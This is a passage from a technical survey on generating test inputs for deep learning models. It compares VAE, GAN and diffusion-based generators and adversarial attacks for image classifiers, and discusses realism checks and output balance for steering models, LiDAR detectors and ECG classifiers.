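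This function moves the result towards the boundary between two classes. On MNIST, the model's two highest class probabilities differed by 0.06 on average for Sinvad's images, compared with 0.996 for ordinary test images. Because the decoder mostly produces plausible digits, an image on the model's boundary between 7 and 9 often looks like a mix of the two to people as well.

Kang and colleagues wanted this ambiguity and measured it. They took 100 seeds each from MNIST and EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters, and made boundary images with Sinvad, CW and a one-step attack similar to PGD. About 300 people per dataset rated how much each image resembled the two classes involved. Among the four versions of each seed (the original and one from each method), Sinvad's was the most ambiguous in 55% of cases for digits and 58% for letters.

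Such images are useful for finding where a class ends, but they are weak evidence that a model has failed. If people can't decide between 7 and 9, the answer "9" isn't clearly wrong. This ambiguity probably explains why only 58% of Sinvad's valid digits kept their label in Riccio and Tonella's study. A tester who wants clear errors should keep only the images that raters confidently place in the seed's class.

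The VAE can also cause errors without any search. Kang and colleagues encoded and decoded ImageNet test images, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and gave the results to a ten-class classifier. Its accuracy fell from 67.4% to 59.5% with a large VAE and to 32.6% with a simple one. It therefore makes sense to encode and decode every seed before the search and drop those the model then gets wrong.

The large VAE can need up to 99 GB of graphics memory to train, so Kang and colleagues used a pretrained one. A VAE also reproduces gaps in its training data. If the data include few faces from one ethnic group, the search will rarely generate such faces and is unlikely to expose errors on them.

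### Four generators on three sets of images

Mzoughi and colleagues compared Sinvad and AdvGAN with two generators that alter pixels directly. DeepHunter applies changes such as brightness shifts and rotations, and uses neuron coverage to guide its search. DeepFault identifies neurons whose activity is linked to the model's errors, then alters images to activate them. The researchers ran each generator on ten batches of 100 correctly classified images from each dataset.

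In the table, "seeds with an error" is the share of seeds for which the generator found at least one failing image. A lower LPIPS means the images stayed closer to their seeds.

| Images | Generator | Seeds with an error | Attack success rate | LPIPS | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepHunter | 71% | 38% | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| | DeepFault | 1% | 1% | 0.17 | 0.2 |
| | AdvGAN | 99% | 99% | 0.12 | 15.6 |
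| | Sinvad | 89% | 89% | 0.29 | 57.6 |
| CIFAR10 | DeepHunter | 72% | 6% | 0.23 | 46.3 |
| | DeepFault | 90% | 90% | 0.61 | 1.0 |
| | AdvGAN | 84% | 84% | 0.29 | 25.2 |
| | Sinvad | 52% | 80% | 0.56 | 87.0 |
| ImageNet | DeepHunter | 34% | 2% | 0.22 | 1,080 |
| | DeepFault | 43% | 43% | 0.44 | 743 |
| | AdvGAN | 32% | 32% | 0.30 | 60 |
| | Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 0.94 | 540 |

Sinvad reached a perfect attack success rate on ImageNet because its images were invalid. Its VAE couldn't learn photographs of 300 by 300 pixels, and some of its images were plain black, so the classifier had nothing to recognise. A team that chose a generator by attack success rate alone would have picked Sinvad.

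The VAE seems to be the problem, because the same search has worked with other generative models. Kang and colleagues ran it on small ImageNet images with their larger VAE. When Riccio and Tonella replaced the VAE with BigGAN, raters accepted 60% of the full-size images on which they agreed, which is still a poor result but far better than black squares.

AdvGAN clearly did best on digits. On CIFAR10, DeepFault fooled the model more often than AdvGAN, but its images were about twice as far from their seeds. DeepHunter's low average LPIPS on photographs is weak evidence that its failing images look natural, because 94% to 98% of its images didn't fool the model and the average presumably includes them.

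The run times should also be read with caution, because they come from only ten seeds per generator. Mzoughi and colleagues attribute Sinvad's slowness on the smaller datasets mainly to training its VAE, which happens once and would add almost no time per image in a suite of thousands. AdvGAN's times probably include training too, since a single pass through a network doesn't take a minute. The study measures diversity by how much the size of the changes varies, so its results don't show which generator spreads its errors best over the labels.

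### One search with three generative models

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola et al., 2024) kept the search the same and changed only the model that generates the images. It used VAEs, generative adversarial networks (GANs, which learn to generate images that a discriminator can't tell from real ones) and Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image appears. A text prompt tells it which class to generate.

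Their search minimises the classifier's score for the expected class minus its highest score for any other class. Unlike Sinvad's function, this difference measures progress towards an error before the label changes. The program draws 25 images per round, keeps the best ten vectors, and doubles the size of its random changes whenever a round doesn't improve the result. It stops at the first error or after 250 rounds.

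Each combination of model and task had 100 starting images, minus those the classifier already got wrong. Two people then judged every failing image. The table gives the results for the larger of two initial step sizes.

| Task | Generative model | Failing images | Valid | Valid with label kept | Label kept, share of failing images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 99 | 73 | 36 | 36% |
| | GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 | 44% |
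| | Diffusion | 87 | 35 | 12 | 14% |
| SVHN | VAE | 66 | 26 | 8 | 12% |
| | GAN | 83 | 30 | 15 | 18% |
| | Diffusion | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% |
| CIFAR10 | VAE | 39 | 12 | 4 | 10% |
| | GAN | 69 | 22 | 5 | 7% |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | VAE | 14 | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| | GAN | 85 | 71 | 23 | 27% |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 82 | 46 | 53% |
| ImageNet, pizza | VAE | 25 | 20 | 15 | 60% |
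| | GAN | 99 | 86 | 44 | 44% |
| | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% |

The diffusion model produced the most usable failures on photographs of animals, vehicles and objects, but the fewest on both digit tasks. Maryam and colleagues suggest that a model trained on colour pictures adapts poorly to grey digits. The VAE's high percentages on ImageNet are based on few images, because the classifier initially recognised only 14 of the VAE's 100 teddy bears and 25 of its pizzas.

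Generating more failing images didn't always yield more useful ones. On SVHN, the diffusion model generated 95 failing images with the larger step and 66 with the smaller one, but only 4 of the 95 kept their label, compared with 15 of the 66.

The prompt should help keep the image in its class, but Maryam and colleagues set its strength to 3.5 for the starting images and only 1.4 during the search, which probably let images drift towards other classes. Raising the strength during the search is an obvious thing to try when labels change, though it may make errors harder to find.

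The diffusion model took about 1.9 seconds to generate each CIFAR10 image, while the GAN took less than 0.002 seconds. At 25 images per round, an average search took about 11 minutes with diffusion and one second with the GAN. On ImageNet, however, training the GAN took 15 days, while adapting the ready-made diffusion model took half an hour, though it covered only the classes in the test.

### Steering a diffusion model with gradients

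Random search wastes most of the images it draws, and diffusion models are slow to generate each one. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) instead uses gradients in a generator called HyNeA.

1. The diffusion model draws an image X of a chosen class from random noise, and the program checks that the classifier recognises it.
2. The program attaches a trainable copy of parts of the diffusion model. The copy acts on the image through layers whose weights start at zero, so the image doesn't change at first.
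3. The program draws a complete image X′ and computes its loss.
4. It traces the loss back through all the noise-removal steps and adjusts the copy's weights, while the original diffusion model stays fixed.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the classifier makes an error.

For a classifier h and a target label t, the loss is

‖X′ − X‖ + CE(h(X′), t)

The first term is the L2 size of the change. The second is the cross-entropy, which falls as the classifier becomes more confident in t. The diffusion model and the first term keep the image natural, but minimizing the second term can add any feature of the target class, including one that changes the true label. For example, three of the ten ImageNet classes in the experiment are sharks, and removing a tiger shark's stripes is one way to make it look like a great white.

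HyNeA caused an error with every image on all three ImageNet classifiers. It took 64 to 98 seconds per image on average and ran the classifier about 17 to 25 times, compared with about 2,500 times for Mimicry, which blends the latent vectors of two classes in a GAN. However, tracing the loss through the whole image-generation process takes a lot of memory, and the settings that gave the best-looking images took up to 20 minutes per image.

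People said that 79% of HyNeA's images still showed the original class, compared with 29% for Mimicry and 46% for GIFTbench, which appears to be Maryam and colleagues' diffusion search. On a realism scale from 0 to 1, HyNeA averaged 0.75, Mimicry 0.39 and GIFTbench 0.44. Only 20 people took part, and they saw 20 images each from HyNeA and Mimicry but four from GIFTbench. They saw no unaltered images, so we can't tell how far 0.75 falls below the score for the diffusion model's ordinary output.

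### Changing a model of the object

A tester can also let the search vary only quantities with a known meaning, as DeepJanus does when it bends a digit's vector outlines. DeepJanus can't add grain because the outlines have no separate pixels to alter. Riccio and Tonella write that, besides finding errors, the search aims to stay near the frontier between correct and incorrect predictions and to find inputs that differ from one another.

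Bending the outline of a 5 far enough produces a 6, so the original label is reliable only if the tester limits how far each point can move. The input model must also represent everything that matters in a real image. DeepJanus's outlines leave out colour, which may be why so few of its house numbers kept their labels.

For a solid object such as a car, a tester can use a 3D model and vary the light, distance and viewing angle. Building the model takes the most effort. The tester knows the label in advance, unless the object becomes too dark or too small to recognise. The pictures may look artificial, as the plain simulated cars did in Li and colleagues' study.

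### Spreading the errors over the labels

The most direct way to cover all 90 pairs of true and wrong labels in a ten-class task is to rotate the targets: the tester attacks the first cat towards "aeroplane", the second towards "car", and so on. Nine seeds per class allow one attempt at every pair, and 18 allow two. For PGD, the objective becomes

minimise over δ:  L(h(x + δ), t),  subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

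where t is the target for that seed. Sinvad has a targeted version in which f is infinite unless the model predicts t, and HyNeA's loss already contains a target. In Maryam and colleagues' search, the score for t can replace the highest score for any other class.

A simpler method is to run an untargeted attack with a quota, keeping the first two errors for each pair and discarding the rest. This suits a fast generator, but filling the quota for rare pairs is slow. If 0.1% of the errors belong to a given pair, collecting two examples of it takes about 2,000 errors on average.

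A multi-objective search can pursue several goals without assigning them fixed weights. It keeps an image unless another is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The goals could be closeness to an error, a naturalness score, and how few images the suite already has for that pair of labels. The last goal requires the search to track the whole suite, because a search that improves one seed at a time can't take into account that the suite already has enough images for "frog".

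In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues called for a generator that considers attack success, naturalness and output impartiality together, but none of the generators described here does. Sinvad and HyNeA search for errors close to the starting image, and DeepJanus also searches for varied inputs. HyNeA could follow a balanced schedule of target classes with little modification. However, in Weissl and colleagues' ImageNet results, every error received the label that had been the classifier's second choice, so HyNeA's perfect success rate is little evidence of how well it would do with more distant targets.

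A suite's outputs can be spread evenly over the classes while its inputs are still alike. For example, every cat image could show a cat on the same sofa. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) measures the variety of inputs with a VAE. It first filters out images that don't resemble the training data, then divides each latent dimension into intervals and counts which combinations of intervals the suite contains. In one example, with pictures of simple shapes, five dimensions roughly match horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. With ten intervals each, the ten pairs of dimensions have 1,000 possible combinations, and one image covers ten of them, one for each pair. The filter is an automatic validator, so a tester should compare its decisions with people's before relying on the count.

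### What balance costs

Let dⱼ be the smallest change that makes the model give a seed the wrong label j. An untargeted attack needs only the smallest of these distances. A seed from a class attacked equally often towards all C − 1 wrong labels needs, on average,

(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_{C−1}) / (C − 1)

The average distance to the wrong labels can't be smaller than the minimum, and the two are equal only if every wrong label is equally far away. Suppose a cat image's distances to the nine other CIFAR10 labels are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The untargeted attack needs a change of 0.2, while the rotation needs 0.5 on average. If the tester caps the change at 0.45, the untargeted attack still succeeds, but the rotation can reach only three of its nine targets.

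Balancing the outputs of pixel attacks therefore makes the changes more visible or produces fewer errors. In a latent space, the decoder prevents most of the grain, so balancing is more likely to make searches fail. Kang and colleagues report that Sinvad's targeted search failed quite often and that its success rate depended on the pair of digits.

Balancing the outputs may make it easier to confirm that failing images keep their original labels, because it includes errors between distant classes. An attack that turns a cat into a "dog" may really make it look like a dog, but a cat misclassified as a "lorry" probably still looks like a cat. Images with these distant errors could be grainier, however. None of these studies compares naturalness across pairs of classes, so this is a guess that a rating study could test.

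The tester can reduce the total change to the images by choosing which seed goes to which target. Suppose "dog" is 0.2 away from cat A and 0.3 from cat B, while "lorry" is 0.6 away from A and 0.4 from B. Untargeted attacks turn both into "dog", for a total change of 0.5. Sending A to "lorry" and B to "dog" raises the total to 0.9, but sending A to "dog" and B to "lorry" raises it only to 0.6. For a full suite, the tester attacks every seed towards all nine labels, then uses a standard assignment algorithm to find the balanced set with the smallest total change. With 90 seeds, this takes 810 attacks. At 90 seconds each, HyNeA would need about 20 hours, and probably longer because distant targets are harder.

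Balancing the suite gives every pair of classes the same number of images, so the tester should first save each pair's success rate, which can reveal faults in the model. Kang and colleagues swapped some training labels between digits that models rarely confuse, such as 0 and 1, and retrained the model. With up to 10% of the labels swapped, the success rate of Sinvad's targeted search had a correlation of 0.88 with the amount of swapping, compared with 0.53 for the error rate on ordinary test images.

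### A checklist for accepting a suite

A tester should generate more images than the suite needs, because label checks will remove some. If 21% of images lose their label, as HyNeA's did, and each of the 90 pairs starts with two images, about four pairs will have no images left. With three images per pair, about one pair will. Pairs of similar classes will probably lose more than the average, so they need the most spares.

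The order of the checks matters because removing images changes the balance of those that remain. The team should set the limits before it sees the results.

1. **Seeds.** Every class has the same number of seeds, and the model labels them all correctly. If the generator uses an encoder and decoder, the model still does so after each seed has passed through both.
2. **Saved files.** The model makes the same errors when the tester reloads the images from disk.
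3. **Labels.** People who haven't seen the seeds name the class of each failing image, or of a random sample if the suite is large. The tester mixes in unaltered images, drops anything that raters can't classify, and corrects any label they agree has changed. An image stays in the suite only if the model's answer is still wrong.
4. **Naturalness.** Raters judge the failing images together with real ones from the setting where the model will work, and the difference is within the tolerance. A security test may not need this check.
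5. **Balance.** The tester rebuilds the confusion matrix from the remaining images. No wrong label exceeds its agreed share of the errors, and every pair that the team wants to cover has enough images.
6. **Variety.** The images for each pair come from several seeds with different backgrounds, poses or handwriting.
7. **Records.** The suite comes with the generator's settings, the number of attempts and successes for every pair, and the number of images that each check removed.

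## Naturalness and balance for driving cameras, laser scanners and heart signals

Almost anyone can judge whether a photograph of a dog looks natural, but few people can judge a heart recording or a laser scan, which is a list of 100,000 points or more. For data from instruments, a tester needs to ask whether the instrument could have recorded these numbers in the place where the model will work. The scene must be possible, and the instrument must be able to turn it into exactly these readings. The answer can differ from a rater's impression. A genuine scan may look broken because a black car absorbed most of the laser light, and a scan in which every point has moved slightly may look perfect even when the scanner could not have recorded it.

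Output balance also needs a new definition, because a steering model returns an angle, a laser-scan detector returns a list of boxes, and a heart classifier has some very rare classes.

### Camera images that fit the scene

Air and lenses change an image differently at different distances. In haze, the colour that reaches the camera from an object d metres away is roughly

I = J · e^(−βd) + A · (1 − e^(−βd))

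where J is the object's colour in clear air, A is the colour of the haze and β is its density. With β at 0.01 per metre, a pedestrian 10 metres away keeps 90% of the contrast, and one 100 metres away keeps 37%. A program that spreads the same grey veil over the whole picture therefore produces haze that doesn't occur on a real road. *Putting Image Manipulations in Context* presents a method that takes distances from stereo images and uses them to simulate haze and defocus more realistically. It describes person detectors whose performance collapsed after barely perceptible changes, with these effects as well as with standard ones.

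The steering angle recorded with a frame stays correct as long as a change to the image leaves the road where it was. Adding haze leaves the road in place, and a hazy frame usually still shows which way the road bends, unlike the white road scenes from DeepXplore and DeepTest. Mirroring the frame reverses the sign of the angle, and shifting it sideways changes the angle by an amount the tester has to calculate. Any driver can judge whether a scene looks real and roughly where the road goes, but nobody can read the correct angle from a picture to within two degrees. So the tester has to rely on rules about which changes preserve the angle, and can use raters to catch gross errors.

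### Errors and balance in two-degree bins

Harel-Canada and colleagues divided steering angles from −25° to 25° into 25 bins, so each is 2° wide. A prediction counts as an error if it falls in a different bin from the recorded angle, so a difference of 0.1° counts if it crosses a bin boundary, while a difference of 1.9° may not.

If the recorded angles are spread evenly within their bins, an error of e degrees crosses a bin boundary with probability e/w, capped at 1, where w is the bin width. Bin width also affects evenness, and the last column below shows the evenness of a large set of predictions spread uniformly between −5° and 5°.

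| Bin width | Number of bins | Chance that a 1° error counts | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 100 | 100% | 0.65 |
| 1° | 50 | 100% | 0.59 |
| 2° | 25 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 5° | 10 | 20% | 0.30 |
| 10° | 5 | 10% | 0 |

The predictions are the same in every row, so a steering model's evenness can't be interpreted without the bin width. An odd number of bins is sensible because it puts straight ahead in the middle of a bin. With an even number, such as 24 or 26, 0° would be a boundary, and a tiny wobble on a straight road would count as an error.

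It is better to count an error whenever the prediction differs from the recorded steering angle by more than a set tolerance, which should be smaller at higher speeds. Suppose a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase turns its front wheels by 1° for every 15° at the steering wheel. If the steering wheel is 2° off for one second, the car drifts sideways by about 4 centimetres at 10 metres per second and about 39 centimetres at 30 metres per second.

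As with classifiers, a steering model's outputs tend to stay balanced when attacks fail. On DAVE2 under PGD, neuron coverage at the four thresholds had correlations of 0.30, −0.16, −0.45 and −0.34 with attack success, and of −0.36, 0.13, 0.41 and 0.34 with output evenness. The two sets are similar in size but opposite in sign, so evenness added little information about this model.

An untargeted attack on a steering model can push the angle in only two directions. For PGD, Harel-Canada and colleagues used the squared error (h(x) − y)², whose gradient pushes the prediction further in the direction of its existing error. A model that steers slightly too far left on most frames will therefore probably steer hard left on most attacked frames. If half the predictions fell in each of the two outermost bins, evenness would be 0.22. To get more varied errors, the tester can give each frame a target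 angle, such as 5° or 10° to the left or right of the recorded one.

### Balance against the angles found in use

Drivers hold the wheel nearly straight most of the time, so a test suite whose outputs cover all 25 bins equally has far more sharp turns than ordinary driving. Such a suite is useful for testing how the model handles sharp turns, but estimating how often the model fails in use requires steering angles in the same proportions as ordinary driving.

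The tester can measure how far the predictions are from those proportions. If pₖ is the share of predictions in bin k and qₖ is that bin's share of the angles recorded in use, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is

D = Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

which is zero when the two distributions match. Evenness is a special case of this measure. If all C bins are equally common in use, then D = log C − H, where H is the entropy of the predictions, and evenness equals 1 − D / log C. A tester who reports evenness for a steering model is therefore comparing it with a world in which hairpin bends are as common as straight roads.

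Suppose 10% of driving is left turns, 80% is straight and 10% is right turns. Predictions in those proportions have a divergence of 0 but an evenness of only 0.58. Predictions split equally among the three have an evenness of 1 and a divergence of 0.51.

The divergence becomes infinite if a prediction falls in a bin that never occurred in use. It also ignores how far apart the bins are. Sorting the angles avoids both problems because it needs no bins. The tester takes equal numbers of predicted and recorded angles, sorts each list, pairs the angles by rank and averages the absolute differences. For predictions of −3°, 0°, 1° and 10° and recorded angles of −2°, 0°, 0° and 2°, the differences are 1°, 0°, 1° and 8°, so the distance is 2.5°.

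Like evenness, both measures ignore whether individual predictions are right, so the tester still needs the error rate.

A team that wants one suite to serve both purposes can test an equal number of frames from each range of angles and weight the results afterwards. If the model fails on 2% of straight frames, 20% of left turns and 30% of right turns, the plain average is 17%, but the average weighted by the shares above is 6.6%. Weighting works for ordinary frames and for frames changed without regard to the model's response, such as by adding simulated haze, but not for frames that a generator kept because the model failed on them.

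The reference angles have to come from the roads where the car will drive, because angles are distributed very differently on a motorway and a mountain pass. *Scenic* (2020) presents a language for describing driving scenes, and a program can generate test sets from these descriptions. Its examples include one test set of scenes at noon in sunshine and another of scenes at midnight in rain. It suggests that a manufacturer might choose desert or forest roads depending on where its cars will mainly drive.

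### What a laser scanner can record

A LiDAR scanner sends out laser pulses in known directions and measures how long each takes to return, which gives the distance, or range, to whatever it hit. For a pulse sent at horizontal angle θ and vertical angle φ that returns from range r, the scanner records a point at

x = r cos φ cos θ,  y = r cos φ sin θ,  z = r sin φ

A laser scanner records the intensity, or strength, of the returning light. A full turn of the scanner produces a point cloud, which a detector uses to draw boxes around cars, people and other obstacles.

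The scanner sets the two angles of each pulse, so the scene can change only the range, the intensity and whether the pulse returns. An attack that moves points freely in x, y and z breaks this rule. Moving a point 20 centimetres sideways at a range of 10 metres changes its direction by 1.1°, and the scanner may have no beam there.

A solid object also hides whatever is behind it. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for LiDAR perception, inserts recorded vehicles into other scenes and uses three rules to keep the result physically possible. If an inserted point lies behind everything its beam already hit, the program discards the point. If it lies in front of all the other returns on that beam, the program removes those returns. If it lies between two returns, which can happen when a beam partly passes an edge or a fence, the program removes only the farther ones.

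The intensity of a laser return depends on the surface material, the angle at which the beam hits it, and the range. Light returning from a surface wider than the beam weakens roughly with the square of the range, so moving a point from 10 to 20 metres should cut its raw intensity to about a quarter. Some scanners correct for this, so the tester should compare altered points with real returns from the same scanner.

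1. Every point lies on one of the scanner's beams, within its angular accuracy.
2. No beam has more returns than the scanner can record.
3. Every inserted object casts a shadow, with no points where it blocks the beam.
4. The number of points on an object fits its distance. A car at 40 metres should have about a sixteenth of the points it would have at 10 metres.
5. Each intensity falls within the spread of real returns from similar surfaces at that range.

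The model under test can't check whether a scanner could have produced the points it receives. Sun, Cao and colleagues found that LiDAR detectors ignored occlusion patterns, which left them open to fake vehicles. A detector may therefore confidently report a car that the scanner could not have seen. People can spot a floating car when they view the points on a screen, but they need a program to find a point half a degree off its beam.

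### Small measurement errors on five detectors

In *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) applied random changes about as large as those a working scanner produces, rather than searching for the worst change. They used 3,769 scans from KITTI, a public driving dataset with a stated distance accuracy of 2 centimetres, and moved points by at most that distance. In other tests they removed or added points on obstacles to imitate darker or more reflective surfaces, or deleted one point in 10,000.

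They ran five detectors, including one from Apollo, Baidu's driving system. The table gives the change in the number of obstacles detected, as a share of the number detected in the unaltered scans. Its figures for the first test come from the version that chose points uniformly from the whole scan.

| Detector | Points moved up to 2 cm | 60% of obstacle points removed | 67% more obstacle points | One point in 10,000 removed |
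|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillar | 9.6% | 20.8% | 4.0% | 0% |
| PointRCNN | 17.5% | 23.5% | 13.2% | 0.1% |
| Voxel RCNN | 4.9% | 15.0% | 5.2% | 0% |
| TED | 0% | 9.8% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Apollo | 6.5% | 20.1% | 4.1% | 2.5% |

These results are useful because the changes can occur without an attacker and a 2-centimetre shift doesn't alter where the obstacles are. They also show that some detectors are much more stable than others. TED and Voxel RCNN may have an advantage partly because they detect only cars, which are large.

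These shifts differ somewhat from real scanner errors, though, because Pham and colleagues changed the coordinates, while a range error moves a point only along its beam. If a shift has a random direction in three dimensions, the component along the beam averages half the shift's length, and the other component moves the point sideways. A sideways shift of 2 centimetres changes the direction by 0.23° at 5 metres but only by 0.023° at 50 metres, so the problem mainly affects nearby objects. A stricter test would convert each point to a direction and a range, add the error to the range alone, and convert it back. A team can measure realistic errors by scanning a still scene several times from a parked car.

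The largest effects may also be overstated, because the test in the third column may have removed too many points. Pham and colleagues took their figures for surface colour from an earlier study. If a black car returns 60% as many points as a white one, changing it from black to white adds 67%, as in the fourth column, but changing it from white to black removes 40%, not 60%.

Comparing repeated runs of Apollo on unaltered scans would also show how much of its 2.5% is ordinary variation. Pham and colleagues attribute Apollo's sensitivity to a filter that adds up confidence over all the points in a region, so losing one point can push an obstacle below the threshold. That is plausible, but detectors can also give different results for identical scans. PointRCNN's count varied by four to seven obstacles between runs on the same data.

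### Editing and generating whole scans

A team has to add or change objects to test rare scenes. Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues (2025) describe the trade-off between simulators and recordings. A simulator can produce any scene but lacks real intensity responses and material-dependent effects, while recordings have true sensor characteristics but give the tester less control.

Editing recordings is a compromise between the two. *Generating Realistic and Diverse Tests for LiDAR-Based Perception Systems* (Christian, Woodlief and Elbaum, 2023) edits real scans while preserving realism invariants, which are properties that every edited scan must keep. The method also creates an automatic check for each test, so nobody has to label the new scans by hand. It generated over 50,000 tests for five perception systems and found errors that could have real consequences, with a low rate of false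 positives. The invariants matter most in this approach, because an edited scan can still be unrealistic in a way that none of them covers.

When a car combines several sensors, all of them have to record the same edit. *MultiTest* (2024) inserts objects into camera images and LiDAR scans together. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) covers vehicles that share what they detect, so an inserted lorry has to appear correctly from several positions at once. Faults can also affect several sensors. *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (2023) lists conditions that degrade LiDAR data and links many of them to known camera problems, such as reflections and transparent surfaces. A tester can use this list to choose realistic faults, because strong reflections in the image may never occur with a perfect scan.

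Generative models can build in some of the scanner's geometry. *Learning to Generate Realistic LiDAR Point Clouds* presents LiDARGen, which generates each scan as a panorama of directions instead of as free points, and describes the results as physically feasible. This makes the points fit the scanner's beams, but the scene may still be odd. In *LidarDM*, Zyrianov, Che and colleagues (2025) first generate a moving three-dimensional world and then simulate what the scanner would record in it, so the objects' shadows and labels come from the same model of the world.

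A team can test a simulator's realism with a detector trained only on real scans. *LiDARsim* (2020) ran such a detector on a real and a simulated test set and compared the scores. Similar scores are encouraging, but the detector could miss 20% of the cars in both sets for different reasons. The team learns more by recreating recorded scenes in the simulator and checking whether the detector misses the same cars. If it misses different cars, an approach from *Towards Zero Domain Gap* (2023) can help find the reason. It uses the real scan to correct one feature of the simulated scan at a time, for example by deleting points that did not return in reality or adding extra echoes.

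Researchers have studied LiDAR less than cameras. The review *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) counts 40 studies of camera perception, 17 of LiDAR and 7 of radar.

### Balanced outputs for a detector

A detector can miss an obstacle, report one that isn't there, put a box in the wrong place or assign the wrong class. Measuring how evenly predictions are spread across classes captures only some of these errors, because a missed cyclist, for example, has no predicted class. It makes more sense to count each kind of error separately for each class and distance range.

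The scenes used by Pham and colleagues contain 16,895 vehicles, 2,446 pedestrians, 893 cyclists and 636 other obstacles. Because 81% of these are vehicles, an overall detection rate mostly describes vehicles. If a detector began missing half of the cyclists, its overall rate would fall by only about two percentage points. Equal numbers of each class would make those misses visible, but streets with as many cyclists as cars are rare in most places. The tester can instead choose more scenes that contain cyclists while keeping each scene realistic.

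Woodlief's 2025 dissertation, *Bridging the Semantic Gap between Autonomous Vehicle Requirements and Complex Sensor Data*, includes a method for achieving a related kind of balance. The method builds tests from real data to cover a variety of the descriptions a perception system can produce. For a car, those descriptions include where things are and how they relate to each other, so a cyclist beside the car and a cyclist far ahead should count as different outputs.

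### Heart signals without square steps

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a series of voltage readings that shows the heart's electrical activity. Limiting how much an attack can change each reading doesn't keep the signal plausible. PGD usually moves each reading up or down by the full budget ε, so two neighbouring readings can end up 2ε further apart. When plotted, this looks like a square wave, which the heart doesn't produce.

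Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, smoothed the change as part of the attack. (*Nature Medicine* published a version in 2020 as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*.) Their altered signal is

x′ = x + (1/m) Σ θ ⊛ Kᵢ

where θ is a list of adjustable numbers, one for each reading, and ⊛ replaces each number with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights K come from bell-shaped curves of m different widths, covering between 5 and 19 readings. The program changes θ to raise the model's loss while keeping every number in θ between −ε and ε. An average of numbers within those limits also stays within them, so the smoothed change still respects the budget.

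With a plain average over five readings, the change can differ by at most 2ε/5 between consecutive readings, a fifth of the jump that PGD allows. Smoothing a finished PGD attack would limit the jumps too, but it might remove the pattern that fooled the model. The program instead smooths during the search, so it finds changes that still fool the model after smoothing.

The model was a 13-layer network that classified recordings as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (AF, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms or noise. After the attack, it misclassified 74% of the test recordings it had originally classified correctly.

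A smooth signal isn't necessarily one that a heart could produce. A normal beat begins with a small bump called the P wave, which is absent in atrial fibrillation. If an attack added a smooth bump there to every beat in a recording of atrial fibrillation, a cardiologist might be right to change the diagnosis. A tester should therefore compare the P waves and the intervals between beats before and after the attack. The recording device also limits which signals are possible, because it filters out some frequencies and rounds each reading. Testers can rule out failures that the device could never pass on by applying the same filtering and rounding to the altered signal and running the model again.

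*Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* examines physiological noise instead of optimised changes. Such noise is the better starting point for functional testing, because a recording with added muscle noise resembles one the device will receive in use. Other researchers have worked on defences. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification*, for example, limits how quickly the network's output can change with its input. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* calls PGD the most common attack under an L∞ limit. If a team tests a defence only with ordinary PGD, a good result may show that the model resists square steps without showing that it resists smooth changes.

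### What cardiologists can judge

Crowdsourced raters can't diagnose an ECG, so Han and colleagues asked two clinicians, one of them a specialist in the heart's electrical activity, to compare 250 pairs of original and altered recordings. On average, the clinicians put both recordings in the same class for 246.5 pairs (98.6%). This is strong evidence that the alterations didn't change the correct labels, although seeing the recordings side by side may have encouraged the clinicians to say "same".

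*ECGadv* (2019) reports a study without that problem. Cardiologists diagnosed 48 recordings in random order: 12 originals and three altered versions of each. They gave every altered version the same diagnosis as its original, but 12 originals are too few to rule out occasional changes in diagnosis.

Han and colleagues also asked their clinicians to tell altered recordings from originals in 100 pairs for each attack. The clinicians were right for 95% of the pairs with ordinary PGD and 62% with smoothing. If they guessed whenever they didn't recognise the altered recording, and were right half the time when guessing, they recognised it in 90% and 24% of the pairs. The smoothed signals are therefore much harder to spot, but Han and colleagues' description of them as "indistinguishable" is too strong. The test also involved only two clinicians, who can't represent all cardiologists.

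Specialists' time is expensive, so a program should first remove signals with impossible jumps or frequencies. A distance measure that suits the data can also help. In a survey for *ECGadv*, most people found changes less noticeable when the attack minimised a smoothness measure than when it minimised the L2 size.

Han and colleagues also made 1,000 versions of one altered recording by adding small random changes and smoothing it again. The model got all of them wrong. This makes the failure more credible because it doesn't depend on an exact set of readings, but the 1,000 versions still count as one fault in a test suite.

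### Balance when a diagnosis is rare

Han and colleagues kept 10% of the dataset's 8,528 recordings for testing. The third column below assumes that the test set had the same mix of classes as the full dataset. The last column uses the standard approximation that if a model makes no errors on n independent recordings, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true error rate is about 3/n.

| Class | Share of recordings | Expected in the test set | Highest likely error rate after no errors |
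|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 59.5% | 508 | 0.6% |
| Other rhythm | 28.3% | 242 | 1.2% |
| AF | 8.9% | 76 | 4% |
| Noise | 3.3% | 28 | 11% |

A test suite with the natural mix of classes provides the least evidence about the rare ones, even though missing a case of atrial fibrillation (AF) can do serious harm. The tester needs extra AF recordings from different patients, because hundreds of altered copies of the same 76 recordings would not add the missing variety.

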